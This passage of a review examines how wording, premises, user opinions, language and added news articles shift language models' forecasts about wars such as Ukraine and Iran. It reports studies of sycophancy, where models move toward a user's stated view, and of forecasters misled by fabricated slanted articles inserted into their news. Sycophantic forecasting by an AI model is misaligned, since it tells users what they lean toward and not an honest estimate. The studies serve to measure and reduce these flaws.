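The researchers also asked about the return on a single day two, five or ten years later. The average profit, which they could calculate without waiting for those days to arrive, was between 0.007 and 0.008, compared with 0.002 for the next day. The more complicated prompt for distant days may explain some of the increase.

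### Claims, labels and two ways to read a probability

Two tests from autumn 2026 used no forecasts, but they help explain where complement gaps come from. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (Imel and Jin, 2026) had three small models, with 3 to 4 billion parameters, play participants in an opinion simulation. Each participant received a claim, its own earlier probability and its neighbours' reported probabilities, then gave a new probability. The reversed version replaced the claim with its opposite and every probability p with 1 − p, so the two answers should add up to 1.

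Qwen3-4B's paired answers added up to 1.18 on average across 2,304 situations from a running simulation. On 48 real fact-checking claims, they exceeded 1 by an average of 0.19. The average absolute gap on those claims was larger, at 0.33, because some pairs added up to less than 1. The gap averaged +0.35 for true claims and only +0.02 for false ones, whereas a uniform tendency to agree would have raised both.

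The clearest results come from 24 invented situations with exactly two outcomes, such as a box that contains either a red token or a blue one. In all three models, the complement gap was two to ten times as large as the effect of a paraphrase. Repeating questions 80 times in a subset of the situations did not remove the gap. Imel and Jin also replaced "is blue" with "is not red", which widened the gap in Qwen and Llama but narrowed it in Gemma, so trouble with the word "not" can't be the whole explanation.

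Imel and Jin's results differ from those for o1-mini, which failed paraphrase and negation checks about equally often. Imel and Jin switched off random sampling in their main test, so less noise obscured the difference between the two checks. Their models are also much smaller than o1-mini, and their questions are far simpler than forecasts.

The gap also changed direction. When the researchers restored an official source to Qwen's simulation prompts, its average gap went from +0.18 to −0.11. A forecaster's gap measured without news therefore can't be used as a fixed correction for its forecasts made with news.

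Li, He and Li (2026) show in *Beyond Calibration* that the gap also depends on how researchers obtain the probability. They can compute how likely the model is to begin its answer with "yes" rather than "no" (a token-based probability), or they can have the model write a number. Li, He and Li used 160 texts, each with one of three labels, and asked both whether a given label applied and whether it did not. Besides Qwen3.8-27B, they tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text.

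| System | Average size of the complement gap | Average gap with its sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B, token-based | 0.293 | −0.264 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated number | 0.122 | +0.054 |
| Jev | 0.064 | +0.054 |

Qwen leaned toward "no" on the token-based measure, favouring it for both questions in 196 of 480 pairs. When it stated numbers, it leaned toward "yes", favouring "yes" for both questions in 47 pairs and "no" for both in 10. A test of acquiescence should therefore collect probabilities the same way the forecasting system does.

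Jev's gap was about five times its noise floor of 0.013. Most of its lean toward "yes" came from the plain questions rather than the negated ones. Exactly one of three labels applied to each text, so the average probability of a label should have been 0.33, but Jev's average was 0.38. Its gaps were larger where it was unsure, averaging 0.142 for probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7 and 0.018 for those within 0.1 of 0 or 1. If forecasting models behave the same way, close geopolitical questions will show the largest gaps.

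### Acquiescence in the silicon crowd

The best-known claim of acquiescence (a bias towards yes) in real forecasts comes from Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*. Between October 2023 and January 2024, they put 31 yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament to 12 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The topics included conflict in the Middle East, interest rates and English elections. The average probability of yes across 1,007 forecasts was 57.35%, but only 14 of the questions (45%) resolved yes.

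Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that this excess may be the machine equivalent of acquiescence. This is a reasonable guess, but the study can't confirm it because the researchers didn't give the models reversed versions of the questions. The models might instead overestimate how often newsworthy events happen, or treat the existence of a question as a sign that the event is likely.

Reversed questions would distinguish between these explanations. If the models agree with whatever statement they see, their forecasts for the opposites should also average more than 50%. If both sides averaged 57%, the complement gap would be 0.14. If the models instead expect too many events to happen, the opposites should average about 43%, and the gap would be zero even though the forecasts for the original questions were still too high.

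The sample is also small, with many forecasts but only 31 question outcomes. If 57% had been the right average and the questions were independent, 14 or fewer would still have resolved yes about one time in ten. The study is suggestive evidence that the models of 2023 gave probabilities that were too high, and weaker evidence that agreement was the reason.

### When both questions contain the same premise

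A complement gap of zero doesn't mean that the wording had no effect. Suppose a model gives 0.20 to the army controlling Velmar and 0.80 to the opposite. Both questions then get the same opening, "Now that Velmar's defence is collapsing", and the forecasts become 0.50 and 0.50. The complement gap is

0.20 + 0.80 − 1 = 0 without the premise and 0.50 + 0.50 − 1 = 0 with it.

The arbitrage violation is also zero in both cases, even though the premise raised the forecast from 0.20 to 0.50. If 0.20 was the correct probability, this increase adds 0.09 to the expected Brier score. A paraphrase check won't detect the shift either if the paraphrase keeps the premise.

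This happens because the negation check compares two questions that share the same slant. The premise can change the model's assumptions about the siege, and the model can then give consistent answers based on those assumptions. A user's opinion can have the same effect. If "I'm convinced Velmar is lost" raises one forecast by as much as it lowers the other, a sycophantic model passes the check. Andrews and Sarkar's experiment has the same limitation, since a note that shifted all 14 forecasts without making them less consistent would not have increased the bettor's profit.

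Detecting both problems takes four questions, each in its own conversation. In this example, the model tends slightly to agree and reacts strongly to the premise.

| Version | Army controls Velmar | Army does not control Velmar | Complement gap | Forecast after averaging the pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 0.24 | 0.84 | +0.08 | 0.20 |
| With the premise | 0.54 | 0.54 | +0.08 | 0.50 |

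The last column averages the first forecast with 1 minus the second, as in the correction Hill and Roberts proposed for surveys. Comparing the two forecasts within a row shows the tendency to agree, and comparing the values in the last column shows a premise shift of 0.30. A researcher who ran only the prompts in the second row would find a small complement gap, correct it, and report 0.50.

The four questions still can't show whether the model should have changed its forecast. If the defence really is collapsing and the model had no information about this under the neutral prompt, 0.50 may be the better forecast.

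## Forecasts on real wars and disputes

The most direct way to test framing would be to add premises or slanted wording at random to forecasting questions about real wars, then compare the probabilities a model gives. No published study appears to have done this. Researchers who study real conflicts have mostly changed the news a model reads, the names of the countries or the language of the prompt. Some collected probabilities, and others collected yes-or-no predictions or agreement with statements.

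### Experiments that come close

Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four AI agents the same invented data about attempts to seize an island: 31 past campaigns, 76 expert assessments and 736 simulation runs. Each agent estimated the probability that the attacker would achieve "decisive success" in 2028. The prompt named the two sides as China and Taiwan, as Turkey and Cyprus, or as State A and State B, while the numbers stayed the same. Yang built the data so that the true probability was always 0.58. Each agent analysed ten versions of the data five times under each pair of names, for a total of 600 analyses.

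Before the test, all four agents had rated Turkish success as more likely than Chinese success. When given identical data for the two countries, they generally gave Turkey the higher probability. GPT-5.6 Sol was a partial exception, because its yes-or-no answer on whether success was more likely than not hardly changed with the country name.

A war over Taiwan and a war over Cyprus are different events, and an agent may know something relevant about each, so this isn't framing in the strict sense. Suppose an agent starts at 0.30 for China and 0.60 for Turkey, and the data favor "yes" by a likelihood ratio of 2 in both cases. Bayes' rule gives 0.46 and 0.75, so even a perfectly rational agent would answer "no" for Taiwan and "yes" for Cyprus. But, as Yang points out, someone who only wants to know what the data show also gets the agent's earlier opinion, without any warning.

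That opinion could easily affect the agents' answers, because they chose which past campaigns to count and how much to trust each source. More specific instructions helped in one of Yang's medical tasks, where the agent GLM-5.2 answered that an exposure causes cancer far more often when the data were labeled as being about alcohol than when the same data were labeled as being about a vaccine. Telling it exactly which effect to estimate and which measurements came after the exposure cut that gap from 88 to 54 percentage points.

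*CheatBench* (2026) varies the asker's opinion and keeps the question the same, which is the right comparison, but its questions are about technology, such as a crewed Mars landing by 2040 or fusion power on the grid by 2050. A model gets each of seven such questions on its own, after a line from a believer, and after a line from a sceptic. A shift toward the user's side counts as sycophancy. *CheatBench* chose these questions because forecasts on them had moved in both directions in earlier screening, so the results can't show how common such shifts are. The believer and the sceptic also claim to work in the field, which might justify a small shift.

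### Separating the question's words from the news

A slanted question can change a forecast directly or, as the tests of search agents showed, by changing which articles the model finds. A researcher can separate the two effects by saving the articles found with each wording, then having the model forecast from every combination of wording and article set. The forecasts below are invented.

| | Articles found with the neutral question | Articles found with the slanted question |
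| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral question | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Slanted question | 0.26 | 0.36 |

Ordinary runs alone show a rise from 0.20 to 0.36. Changing only the wording adds 0.06 with the first set of articles and 0.08 with the second, an average of 0.07. Changing only the articles adds 0.08 or 0.10, depending on the wording, an average of 0.09. The two averages add up to the full rise of 0.16.

Most of the studies below changed only the news articles, so they measured something like the move from 0.20 to 0.28. Their results are useful to anyone who pastes news into a prompt, but they don't show how much the wording of the question affects the forecast.

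### Price data, English news and Ukrainian sources

Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of this kind on a real war, *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*. They collected 111 Polymarket questions about Ukraine from January 2025 to January 2026. Sixty-five were about territory, usually whether one side would control a named city by a certain date, and 46 were about diplomacy. Three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini) made predictions at about eight dates per question. A fourth, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, served as a control because its training data extended past the outcomes. Altogether the models made about 93,000 predictions.

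The researchers kept the question the same and changed the information that came with it. In the simplest version, they gave the model an overview of the market and its current price. Other versions added a price chart or English news articles. The full English version contained the chart, the news, a map of the front and comments from Polymarket traders. The last version added Ukrainian military sources, such as army loss reports and posts from 16 Telegram channels.

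Khandoga and colleagues compared each prediction with the market price up to seven days later. They call the average difference "bias", and a positive bias means the model, on average, put the chance of capture above the market price. The table shows the bias in percentage points for predictions seven days ahead on territorial questions.

| What the model saw | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 mini | Average |
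| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market overview and price | +1.8 | +1.0 | +3.2 | +2.0 |
| Full English material | +2.3 | +3.4 | +4.6 | +3.4 |
| Ukrainian sources added | +2.0 | +3.3 | +4.3 | +3.2 |

The English material raised the average by 1.4 points. The increase was statistically significant for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adding the Ukrainian sources then reduced the increase by about a sixth. On diplomatic questions, the English material did not lower accuracy, but the Ukrainian military sources made both Gemini 2.5 models about 6% less accurate.

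These shifts are small. Bias accounted for only 2% to 9% of the models' squared error, and the rest was scatter in both directions. A trader might not notice an extra 1.4 points on one question, but it would matter to someone adding up the risks to dozens of towns.

### How well the Ukraine result holds up

Khandoga and colleagues also found that Polymarket's prices were, on average, 3.5 points too high compared with actual outcomes. They write that English news brought the models' bias to +3.4, nearly matching the market's. But the models' bias is measured from the market's prices, not from outcomes, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. If both averages cover the same predictions, the models' forecasts were about 5.5 points too high with price data alone and 6.9 points too high with English news. The researchers do say that the true distortion is probably larger than their estimates.

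Only 3 of the 65 territorial questions resolved yes, so prices on the other 62 had to end near zero. A model that repeated the current price would usually have forecast too high a price for a week later. Part of the +2.0 bias may therefore come from failing to forecast falling prices rather than from a tendency to predict Russian success. Consistent with this, the bias with price data alone grew from −0.3 six hours ahead to +2.0 seven days ahead. The 1.4-point increase is more trustworthy because prices fell equally in both versions.

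The same fall in prices affects how to interpret the paper's most striking figure. When the English material made a model raise its estimate of capture, the change was wrong 64% to 72% of the time. Khandoga and colleagues compare this with 50%, the error rate of a coin toss, but the right comparison is the share of weeks in which prices fell. If prices fell in 70% of the weeks studied, upward changes made at random would also have been wrong about 70% of the time.

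The statistical test probably also treats several changes from one market as separate evidence. The paper reports a probability of less than one in a million that its result arose by chance, but with one observation per market, an error rate of 72% across 65 markets would arise by chance about 4 times in 10,000.

The control model was wrong about as often as the others when it raised its estimates. Khandoga and colleagues conclude that the English texts caused the errors, rather than a lack of information, since the control had already learned the outcomes. Falling prices would explain the similar error rates equally well. It is also unclear how much the control had learned about the outcomes. If it had memorized every outcome and forecast the events themselves, its predictions should have averaged about 3.5 points below the market price, but they averaged 0.35 points above it. It gave a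 probability of 0.33 that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before June, whereas a model that had memorized the outcome should have answered close to 0 or 1.

News articles may not be the main cause of the larger errors. Compared with repeating the current price, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error was 3.5% larger with price data alone, 5.9% larger with news added, and 15.5% larger with the full English material. News alone accounts for only a fifth of the increase from 3.5% to 15.5%, and adding only the chart reduced the error slightly, so the map, the traders' comments or the combination must have caused most of it. In GPT-5 mini, however, news alone accounts for more than half of the increase. None of these changes in accuracy was significant after correction for multiple tests.

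Khandoga and colleagues added sources only from the Ukrainian side, to test whether Ukrainian military reporting helps, not whether balanced reporting does. Ukrainian officers and analysts might be better informed about the front, or they might just be more optimistic about holding it. Either would improve the average, because 62 of the 65 answers are no. Telling these explanations apart would require more cases in which a city fell, or a version that also adds Russian sources.

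The researchers also searched 444 pieces of the models' written reasoning for slanted language. The phrase "advance into" appeared 77 times near Russia and never near Ukraine. The models wrote "if Russia succeeds" 60 times and never wrote "if Ukraine succeeds". The questions could explain some of this contrast, because a model asked whether Russia will capture a city has to discuss Russian advances, whatever the news says. The control model wrote 37 of the 60 "if Russia succeeds" passages, yet it had the lowest bias when it saw only price data, so this language is a poor guide to the probability a model gives.

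### "Will Russia fail to capture the city?"

Khandoga and colleagues also repeated the territorial questions with the polarity reversed, asking whether Russia would "fail to capture" each place. They reversed the market price to match, so 0.10 for capture became 0.90 for failure. Of everything in the study, this comes closest to testing how a question's wording affects forecasts about a real war.

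Sometimes a model contradicted itself across the two versions. In Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, one kind of contradiction outnumbered the other by 47 to 1. The paper calls the more common kind "original-down/anti-up", which is a contradiction only if both parts refer to the probability of capture. If they do, the model put that probability below the market price when asked about capture, but its answer about failure implied a probability above the price.

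For example, the market price might be 0.10 for capture and, reversed, 0.90 for failure. The model gives 0.07 to capture and 0.86 to failure. Its second answer implies a 0.14 probability of capture. The complement gap is 0.07 + 0.86 − 1 = −0.07.

Khandoga and colleagues take the 47:1 ratio to mean that English military reporting is stronger evidence against Russian failure than for Russian capture. A simpler explanation is that the model assigns too little probability to whichever statement it sees, much as several models in the survey-style experiments said "no" too often. The word "fail" may also have had its own effect. The ratio alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and the paper doesn't report how many pairs were contradictory or how large the gaps were. If wording had no effect, the contradictions should have been about equally common in both directions, yet the paper presents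 the check as evidence that wording didn't cause its main result.

### Slanted articles, balanced articles and rumours

Any relevant article, even one that isn't slanted, might raise a forecast. Lu and Zhang (2026) tested this in *The Corroboration Illusion* by adding invented articles to the news read by three forecasting systems built on small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used 500 ForecastBench questions on many topics, all with known answers.

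The researchers first measured how much forecasts varied between identical runs. Across two runs of one system, Qwen-vanilla, forecasts differed by 0.06 on average, and 12% of them crossed 0.5. The researchers then added five balanced articles per question as a placebo, and finally replaced these with five articles slanted toward one answer. The net effect of the slant is the shift with slanted articles minus the shift with balanced ones. The table shows the results for Qwen-vanilla.

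| Five articles added | Average change in the forecast | Net effect of the slant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced | 0.04 higher | |
| Slanted toward yes | 0.22 higher | 0.18 |
| Slanted toward no | 0.10 lower | 0.13 |

After subtracting the placebo effect, articles slanted toward yes and articles slanted toward no had much closer effects. Without that correction, the effect of the yes articles would seem more than twice as large. Their net effect was between 0.13 and 0.22 across the three systems. The systems responded almost equally to the same articles whether they were attributed to a major news agency or an obscure website.

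The balanced articles probably raised forecasts because these small models treat any coverage as a sign that something will happen. Even without added articles, the models' average forecast rose from 0.20 with no retrieved documents to 0.46 with three to five, although only 15% of the questions resolved yes. Part of that increase may be reasonable, since likely events attract more coverage, but the placebo shows that extra articles raise the forecast even when the event is the same.

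The Ukraine study had no balanced articles for comparison. Its English material raised the chance of capture by 1.4 points, but some of that rise could come from adding any text about the city. It matters whether the cause is slanted reporting or the quantity of reporting, because the two call for different remedies. However, Lu and Zhang's figures shouldn't be applied to the war, because their articles were fabricated to support one answer and their models were much weaker.

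Genuine news can mislead a model too. Karkar and Chopra gave models up to ten news extracts per question. On their 25 geopolitical questions, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 88% to 76% (three questions), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 84% to 80% (one question each), and GPT-5's stayed at 84%. On financial questions, all four models became more accurate.

Karkar and Chopra say the model switched to a wrong answer about US tariffs on China because it gave too much weight to rumours. When asked whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June, the model correctly said no without news, but said yes after reading about record highs in the preceding days, which they call recency bias. News also changed how a model interpreted a question. It correctly took "MATS" to be an academic programme until it was given news extracts that were mostly about a truck show with the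 same initials, and then it answered about the show.

War reporting can easily lead to all three errors. An official may say that a city will fall within days, the latest reports may describe an advance, and a headline may say "captured" while fighting continues. Even when the resolution criteria are clear, the model can answer a slightly different question. But Karkar and Chopra picked these cases to illustrate mistakes and used no placebo articles, so their study doesn't show how often slanted reporting was the cause.

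### When the country's name decides the answer

A model can also default to the same answer for a particular country. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, asked Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o whether conflict deaths in each of 22 countries would rise at least 30% above their recent level over the next 30 days. The prompt gave only the country and the dates, and the models answered yes or no.

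Nemkova grouped the countries by the number of English-language news articles per violent event, which ranged from 0.29 for Myanmar to 63.9 for Israel. In the seven countries with the least coverage, Llama predicted escalation in all 210 test cases, and escalation followed in 53 of them. In the four countries with the most coverage (Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland), GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases and missed the five escalations that occurred.

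Nemkova attributes the pattern to gaps in what the models learned about neglected conflicts, but the results for individual countries don't fit that explanation very well. Llama also predicted escalation in all 30 cases for Israel, the country with the most coverage, and in every case for Ukraine, Haiti, Mali and Sudan. It may simply have predicted escalation wherever it associated the country with violence. GPT-4o's uniform "no" is less surprising than it looks, since Belarus and Poland had no escalations.

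Nemkova then added the number of violent events in each of the three preceding months. This lowered most of the scores, but the scoring rule exaggerates the harm. The study uses F1, which combines the share of alarms that were correct (precision) with the share of escalations caught (recall). Always saying yes catches everything, so it scores

2 × 0.252 × 1 / (0.252 + 1) = 0.403

in the countries with little coverage. With the event counts, Llama's score there fell to 0.342, yet the share of its alarms that were correct rose from 25% to 30%. It had stopped giving the same answer every time. GPT-4o did get worse on both measures. A simple statistical model that used recent deaths and events, but not the country's name, scored 0.400 in these countries and 0.402 overall, so the recent data did contain useful information.

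A model that answers yes to every question about Sudan will appear unaffected by slanted wording, because a premise about collapsing defences can't move its answer any further toward yes. Probabilities might still show an effect. Both models are also old now, and neither could search.

### The Ukraine war in 112 languages

Askers on opposite sides of a war also differ in the language they use. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate their agreement with 20 statements about the war in Ukraine, in 112 languages. The statements form ten pairs. In one pair, the first statement is that a fair peace should require Ukraine to accept Russian sovereignty over Crimea, and the second is that Russia should accept Ukrainian sovereignty there. Each model rated each statement ten times in each language,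 for a total of 67,200 scores.

Chupilkin subtracts the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from the average agreement with the pro-Russian ones. The result runs from −100 (fully pro-Ukrainian) to +100 (fully pro-Russian). It was negative in every language, but the size varied:

| Language | Balance |
| --- | --- |
| Ukrainian | −70 |
| Swedish | −54 |
| Russian | −45 |
| Mandarin | −43 |
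| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27 |

Countries whose official languages produced less pro-Ukrainian answers also tended to view Russia more favourably (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries) and to give Ukraine less aid relative to the size of their economies (0.71 across 41 donors). Similarly, models gave more pro-China answers in Mandarin to statements about US-China disputes.

Part of the range may reflect poor comprehension of some languages rather than politics. Suppose a model's average agreement is 20 with the pro-Russian statements and 90 with the pro-Ukrainian ones, a balance of −70. If poor comprehension of a language moves every answer halfway toward 50, the averages become 35 and 70, and the balance becomes −35. The answers would look more pro-Russian only because they were less certain. Chupilkin checked the translations automatically, which is a particular concern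 for a language like Sango. Poor comprehension is a much weaker explanation for the 25-point gap between Ukrainian and Russian, since both languages have a large written record.

The statements cover blame, justification and what a good settlement would look like, so none of this evidence measures forecasts. A model could answer all of them differently and still give the same probability that a town falls by June. The limited evidence on probabilities suggests that language may matter less there. *OptimismBench* (2026) tests whether models systematically give good outcomes too high a probability, using pairs of estimates that should be complementary. Across 17 models, the variance between models was 4.7 times the variance between languages. But the benchmark tests for general optimism, and what counts as a good outcome in a war depends on the side.

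### Iran before and after the first strikes

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested models on the war that began with US and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026, which was absent from their training data. The researchers chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and wrote 42 questions about what might follow. For each question, a model received the news published up to that moment and had to analyse the situation before giving a probability. The study did not randomise the wording of its questions, but some of them show why wording needs attention.

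On the day before the strikes, one question asked whether the United States was likely to strike Iranian territory. Another, in a separate prompt, asked whether it "could" prioritise sanctions or diplomacy over military action. Li, Li and Zhou report that all the models treated strikes as imminent when answering the first question. On the second, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave relatively high probabilities to the diplomatic route, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it a much lower one.

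Li, Li and Zhou conclude that the models attached different weight to reports of progress in the Geneva talks. GPT-5.4 and Gemini may also have favoured whichever outcome the question named, as an acquiescent model would. The two questions can't show whether they did, because they aren't opposites. The United States could put diplomacy first and strike later, and "could" may mean only that something is possible. Li, Li and Zhou could have calculated the complement gap if they had used a direct reversal, asking whether the United States would refrain from strikes by a fixed date.

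Hindsight may also have affected the choice of questions. The researchers selected the turning points by interviewing five people in the Middle East about the moments they remembered best and reviewing the news. They then wrote questions for each moment. Someone writing on 1 March would not have known which missile launches or refinery fires would still seem important a week later. Restricting the model to earlier news doesn't remove this clue, because the question itself shows what somebody thought worth asking.

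The Jerusalem Post published an experiment the same week, on 25 February, with a much stronger premise. Its journalists asked Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT to name the day of a hypothetical US strike on Iran, using the same prompt for all four, and then repeatedly pressed them for a narrower answer. Grok's answer was 28 February. In a later check, a newer version of Grok answered that the day couldn't be known with certainty but, according to the newspaper, gave the same date. The strikes came on 28 February, and claims that Grok had predicted them spread online within minutes.

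The hit is less impressive than it seems. If four chatbots each picked a day at random from a two-week period that included the strike, at least one would be right about a quarter of the time (1 − (13/14)⁴ ≈ 0.26). Talks in Geneva also gave anyone following the news closely a reason to focus on the end of that week. More importantly, asking which day a strike will happen assumes that it will happen. We can't tell from Grok's date what probability it would have given if the journalists had first asked whether the United States would attack at all.

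## Ways of asking that reduce dependence on framing

A remedy for framing should shrink the gap between forecasts for differently worded versions of the same question without making the forecasts less accurate, and its users need to know which kinds of slant it doesn't correct. Shrinking the gap isn't enough on its own, because a model that always answers 0.5 has no gap at all. Only two of the experiments below, on ArbitrageForecaster and on forecasting prompts, used real forecasting questions.

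### Asking about the event and its opposite

One cheap remedy is the averaging that Hill and Roberts proposed for surveys, with the event and its opposite in separate conversations. If a model gives 0.35 to the army controlling Velmar and 0.80 to the opposite, which implies 0.20, the average is

(0.35 + 1 − 0.80) / 2 = 0.275.

The asker can also average the log-odds, which are −0.62 for 0.35 and −1.39 for 0.20. Their mean is −1.00, or a probability of about 0.268, which is the price the trader moved the market to in the arbitrage example. The two methods differ more near 0 and 1. If a model gives 0.89 to an event and 0.01 to its opposite, which implies 0.99 for the event, the plain average is 0.94 and the log-odds average is 0.966. The chance that the event doesn't happen is therefore 6% with the plain average and 3.4% with the log-odds average.

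Imel and Jin show that the plain average's Brier score is lower than the mean of the two wordings' scores by a quarter of the squared complement gap. For a gap of 0.15, the reduction is 0.0056, whatever the outcome. On a single question, the average can't beat the better of the two wordings, because the average always lies further from the outcome. Over many questions, the average can beat either wording used alone if the better wording varies from question to question.

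Imel and Jin tested the average in five rounds of their opinion simulation, with eight participants who could read a record of which outcome had occurred. The table shows the final Brier scores.

| Model | Original claim | Opposite claim | Average of both, used in every round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.147 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.071 | 0.345 | 0.153 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.261 | 0.291 | 0.116 |

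Averaging the forecasts from the two wordings beat the better wording only in Gemma. In Qwen and Llama, the original claim alone would have scored better, but the person asking rarely knows in advance which wording will score better.

Reminding the models that the probabilities of two opposite claims sum to 1 was less dependable. Averaged over both wordings, the reminder improved the final scores of Qwen and Llama but worsened Gemma's from 0.276 to 0.290. When the participants had no record to read, it widened Qwen's complement gap by about 0.1.

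Paleka and colleagues built the correction into ArbitrageForecaster. It writes a logically related question, such as the opposite or a paraphrase, gets forecasts for both from GPT-4o mini, and returns the probability that leaves a trader no guaranteed profit. One pass can leave forecasts inconsistent. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to its paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. ArbitrageForecaster then returns about 0.55 for the first question and 0.65 for the second, even though the two mean the same thing.

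Further passes, each starting from the previous pass's answers, made the forecasts more consistent, especially for opposites. With pairs of questions, each extra pass doubles the number of forecasts, so the maximum of four passes requires 16. However, neither accuracy nor consistency on logical checks that the system hadn't used reliably improved. Asking in both polarities is therefore a good way to remove a lean toward "yes" or "no", but it does little to improve a forecast's accuracy. It also doesn't correct for a premise or an opinion that shifts both answers consistently.

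### Removing the slant before the model reads it

An asker can remove a premise from a forecasting question and ask about it separately. "Now that Velmar's defence is collapsing, will the army control the city on 30 June?" becomes two questions: "Will the army control Velmar on 30 June?" and "What is the state of Velmar's defence, according to this week's reports?" The model then no longer has to challenge the premise unprompted. In the experiments on false premises, models challenged a claim more often when the question asked openly whether it was true. Those experiments scored factual replies, so the benefit for forecasts is an inference.

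Deleting the premise could make the forecast worse. A resident who writes that the last bridge is down may know something no newspaper has reported. The rewritten prompt should keep such details but list them separately as the asker's claims.

The influence of a user's opinion is easier to reduce. Dubois and colleagues found that turning a user's statements into questions reduced sycophancy. Bhalla and Gligorić found a similar effect when they asked Llama 4 Scout which of two written answers was better and added a confident opinion for or against answer A. When the opinion was phrased as an instruction ("Consider that it's certainly A"), Llama chose A about 68 times as often when the opinion favored A as when it opposed A. Phrasing the opinion as a question ("Isn't it certainly A?") reduced that ratio to about 1.05. Other models reacted to such questions more than Llama did, so leaving the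 opinion out altogether is safer.

The order of work matters too. If a model searches before anyone has fixed the resolution criteria, the slanted wording can influence which articles it finds, and the articles can influence which question it thinks it is answering, as when news of a truck show displaced an academic programme with the same initials. A safer order is:

1. Write the resolution criteria.
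2. Write the neutral question and the search terms from those criteria alone.
3. Save the articles.
4. Give the model the same articles with every wording it has to answer.

This keeps slanted wording from producing slanted evidence, but it doesn't remove any slant in the news coverage itself. Rewriting can also change the question's meaning by accident, especially if a model does it. The asker can check for this by imagining several situations on 30 June, such as each side holding half the districts, and seeing whether the old and new questions resolve the same way in each.

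### Listing every outcome

The asker can also list all the possible outcomes and ask for a probability for each, so that the question doesn't single one out. Jhang tested three ways of doing this on four models, using problems with three mutually exclusive outcomes and probabilities that could be calculated.

When the three answers had to sum to 100%, the average error was 8.7 percentage points. It was 7.4 points when the answers were rescaled afterwards instead. Asking about each outcome in a separate conversation and then rescaling gave an error of 7.0 points, which was not significantly better than 7.4. None of the three methods was significantly better at picking the most likely outcome.

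The raw answers in this test summed to between 100% and 103% on average, so rescaling changed them little. Rescaling matters more for real forecasts. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, the total probability for a group of mutually exclusive outcomes was typically off from 100% by 47 percentage points. Rescaling corrects the total, but the individual probabilities can still be wrong.

The list of outcomes can also bias the forecast. Suppose the army has a 0.40 chance of controlling Velmar, and the model, asked about each outcome separately, overestimates every probability by 0.05. With a single alternative, the answers are 0.45 and 0.65, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the army 0.45/1.10, or 0.41. If the asker splits the alternative into four equally likely outcomes, the answers are 0.45 and four of 0.20, and the army's share drops to 0.45/1.25, or 0.36. Because an asker can lower the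 army's share this way, the list should follow from the resolution criteria and be the same for every asker.

### Telling the model not to be swayed

Bhalla and Gligorić compared two kinds of instruction for reducing sycophancy on 500 contested yes/no questions, using a score in which 0 means that the user's push made no difference. The plain instruction told the model not to be sycophantic and not to let the user's premise influence its answer. It helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 somewhat, but it made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic and made Claude Haiku 4.5, which already leaned against users, lean further against them. It worked least well against confident opinions, which had the strongest effect without the instruction.

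The second method showed the model ten worked examples and took it through five steps:

1. Identify what the user's remark suggests.
2. Consider what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite.
3. Reason from general knowledge.
4. Say what the answer would be if the user's assumption were ignored.
5. Give a final answer.

With this prompt, four of the six models scored between −0.09 and 0.06 when users were confident. Gemma 3 4B still scored 0.37. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored −0.37, meaning it answered "yes" more than twice as often when the user pushed toward "no".

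The five-step prompt gave models examples and room to reason, while the plain instruction required a one-word answer, so the comparison doesn't show that imagining the opposite opinion caused the difference. Ten examples of ordinary reasoning might have worked equally well. Bhalla and Gligorić couldn't measure accuracy, because contested questions have no agreed answers, but they checked that the models hadn't started giving the same answer every time and that Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to explicit evidence.

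A forecasting version would need to change the fourth step, because ignoring the asker also discards any useful evidence they have, such as what they have seen at the front line. The model could instead list any checkable facts in the message and set aside the rest, including the asker's hopes.

*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) used a similar method on questions about social stereotypes. The model considers the question in the opposite framing ("women are more emotional" instead of "men are more rational"), writes itself fairness guidelines, and revises its first answer. Across eight small open models, the method cut the difference in bias between positively and negatively worded questions by 92% on average. Other debiasing prompts often reduced bias without narrowing that difference.

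The result gives only limited encouragement for forecasting, because the correct answer to the stereotype questions Lim and colleagues used for this measure was always "unknown". A model that just became more cautious would therefore look both fairer and more consistent. If a forecaster became more cautious in this way, its forecasts would move toward 0.5, making them more consistent but less useful.

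*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) retold medical, legal and moral dilemmas without changing the facts, and the retellings changed 28.6% of the models' decisions on average. Simple instructions and existing ways of adjusting a model's internal signals made the models more sensitive to the retelling. A new method that steers those signals toward the model's own stable values reduced the changes, but using it requires access to the model's internals.

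### Prompts that are meant to improve forecasts

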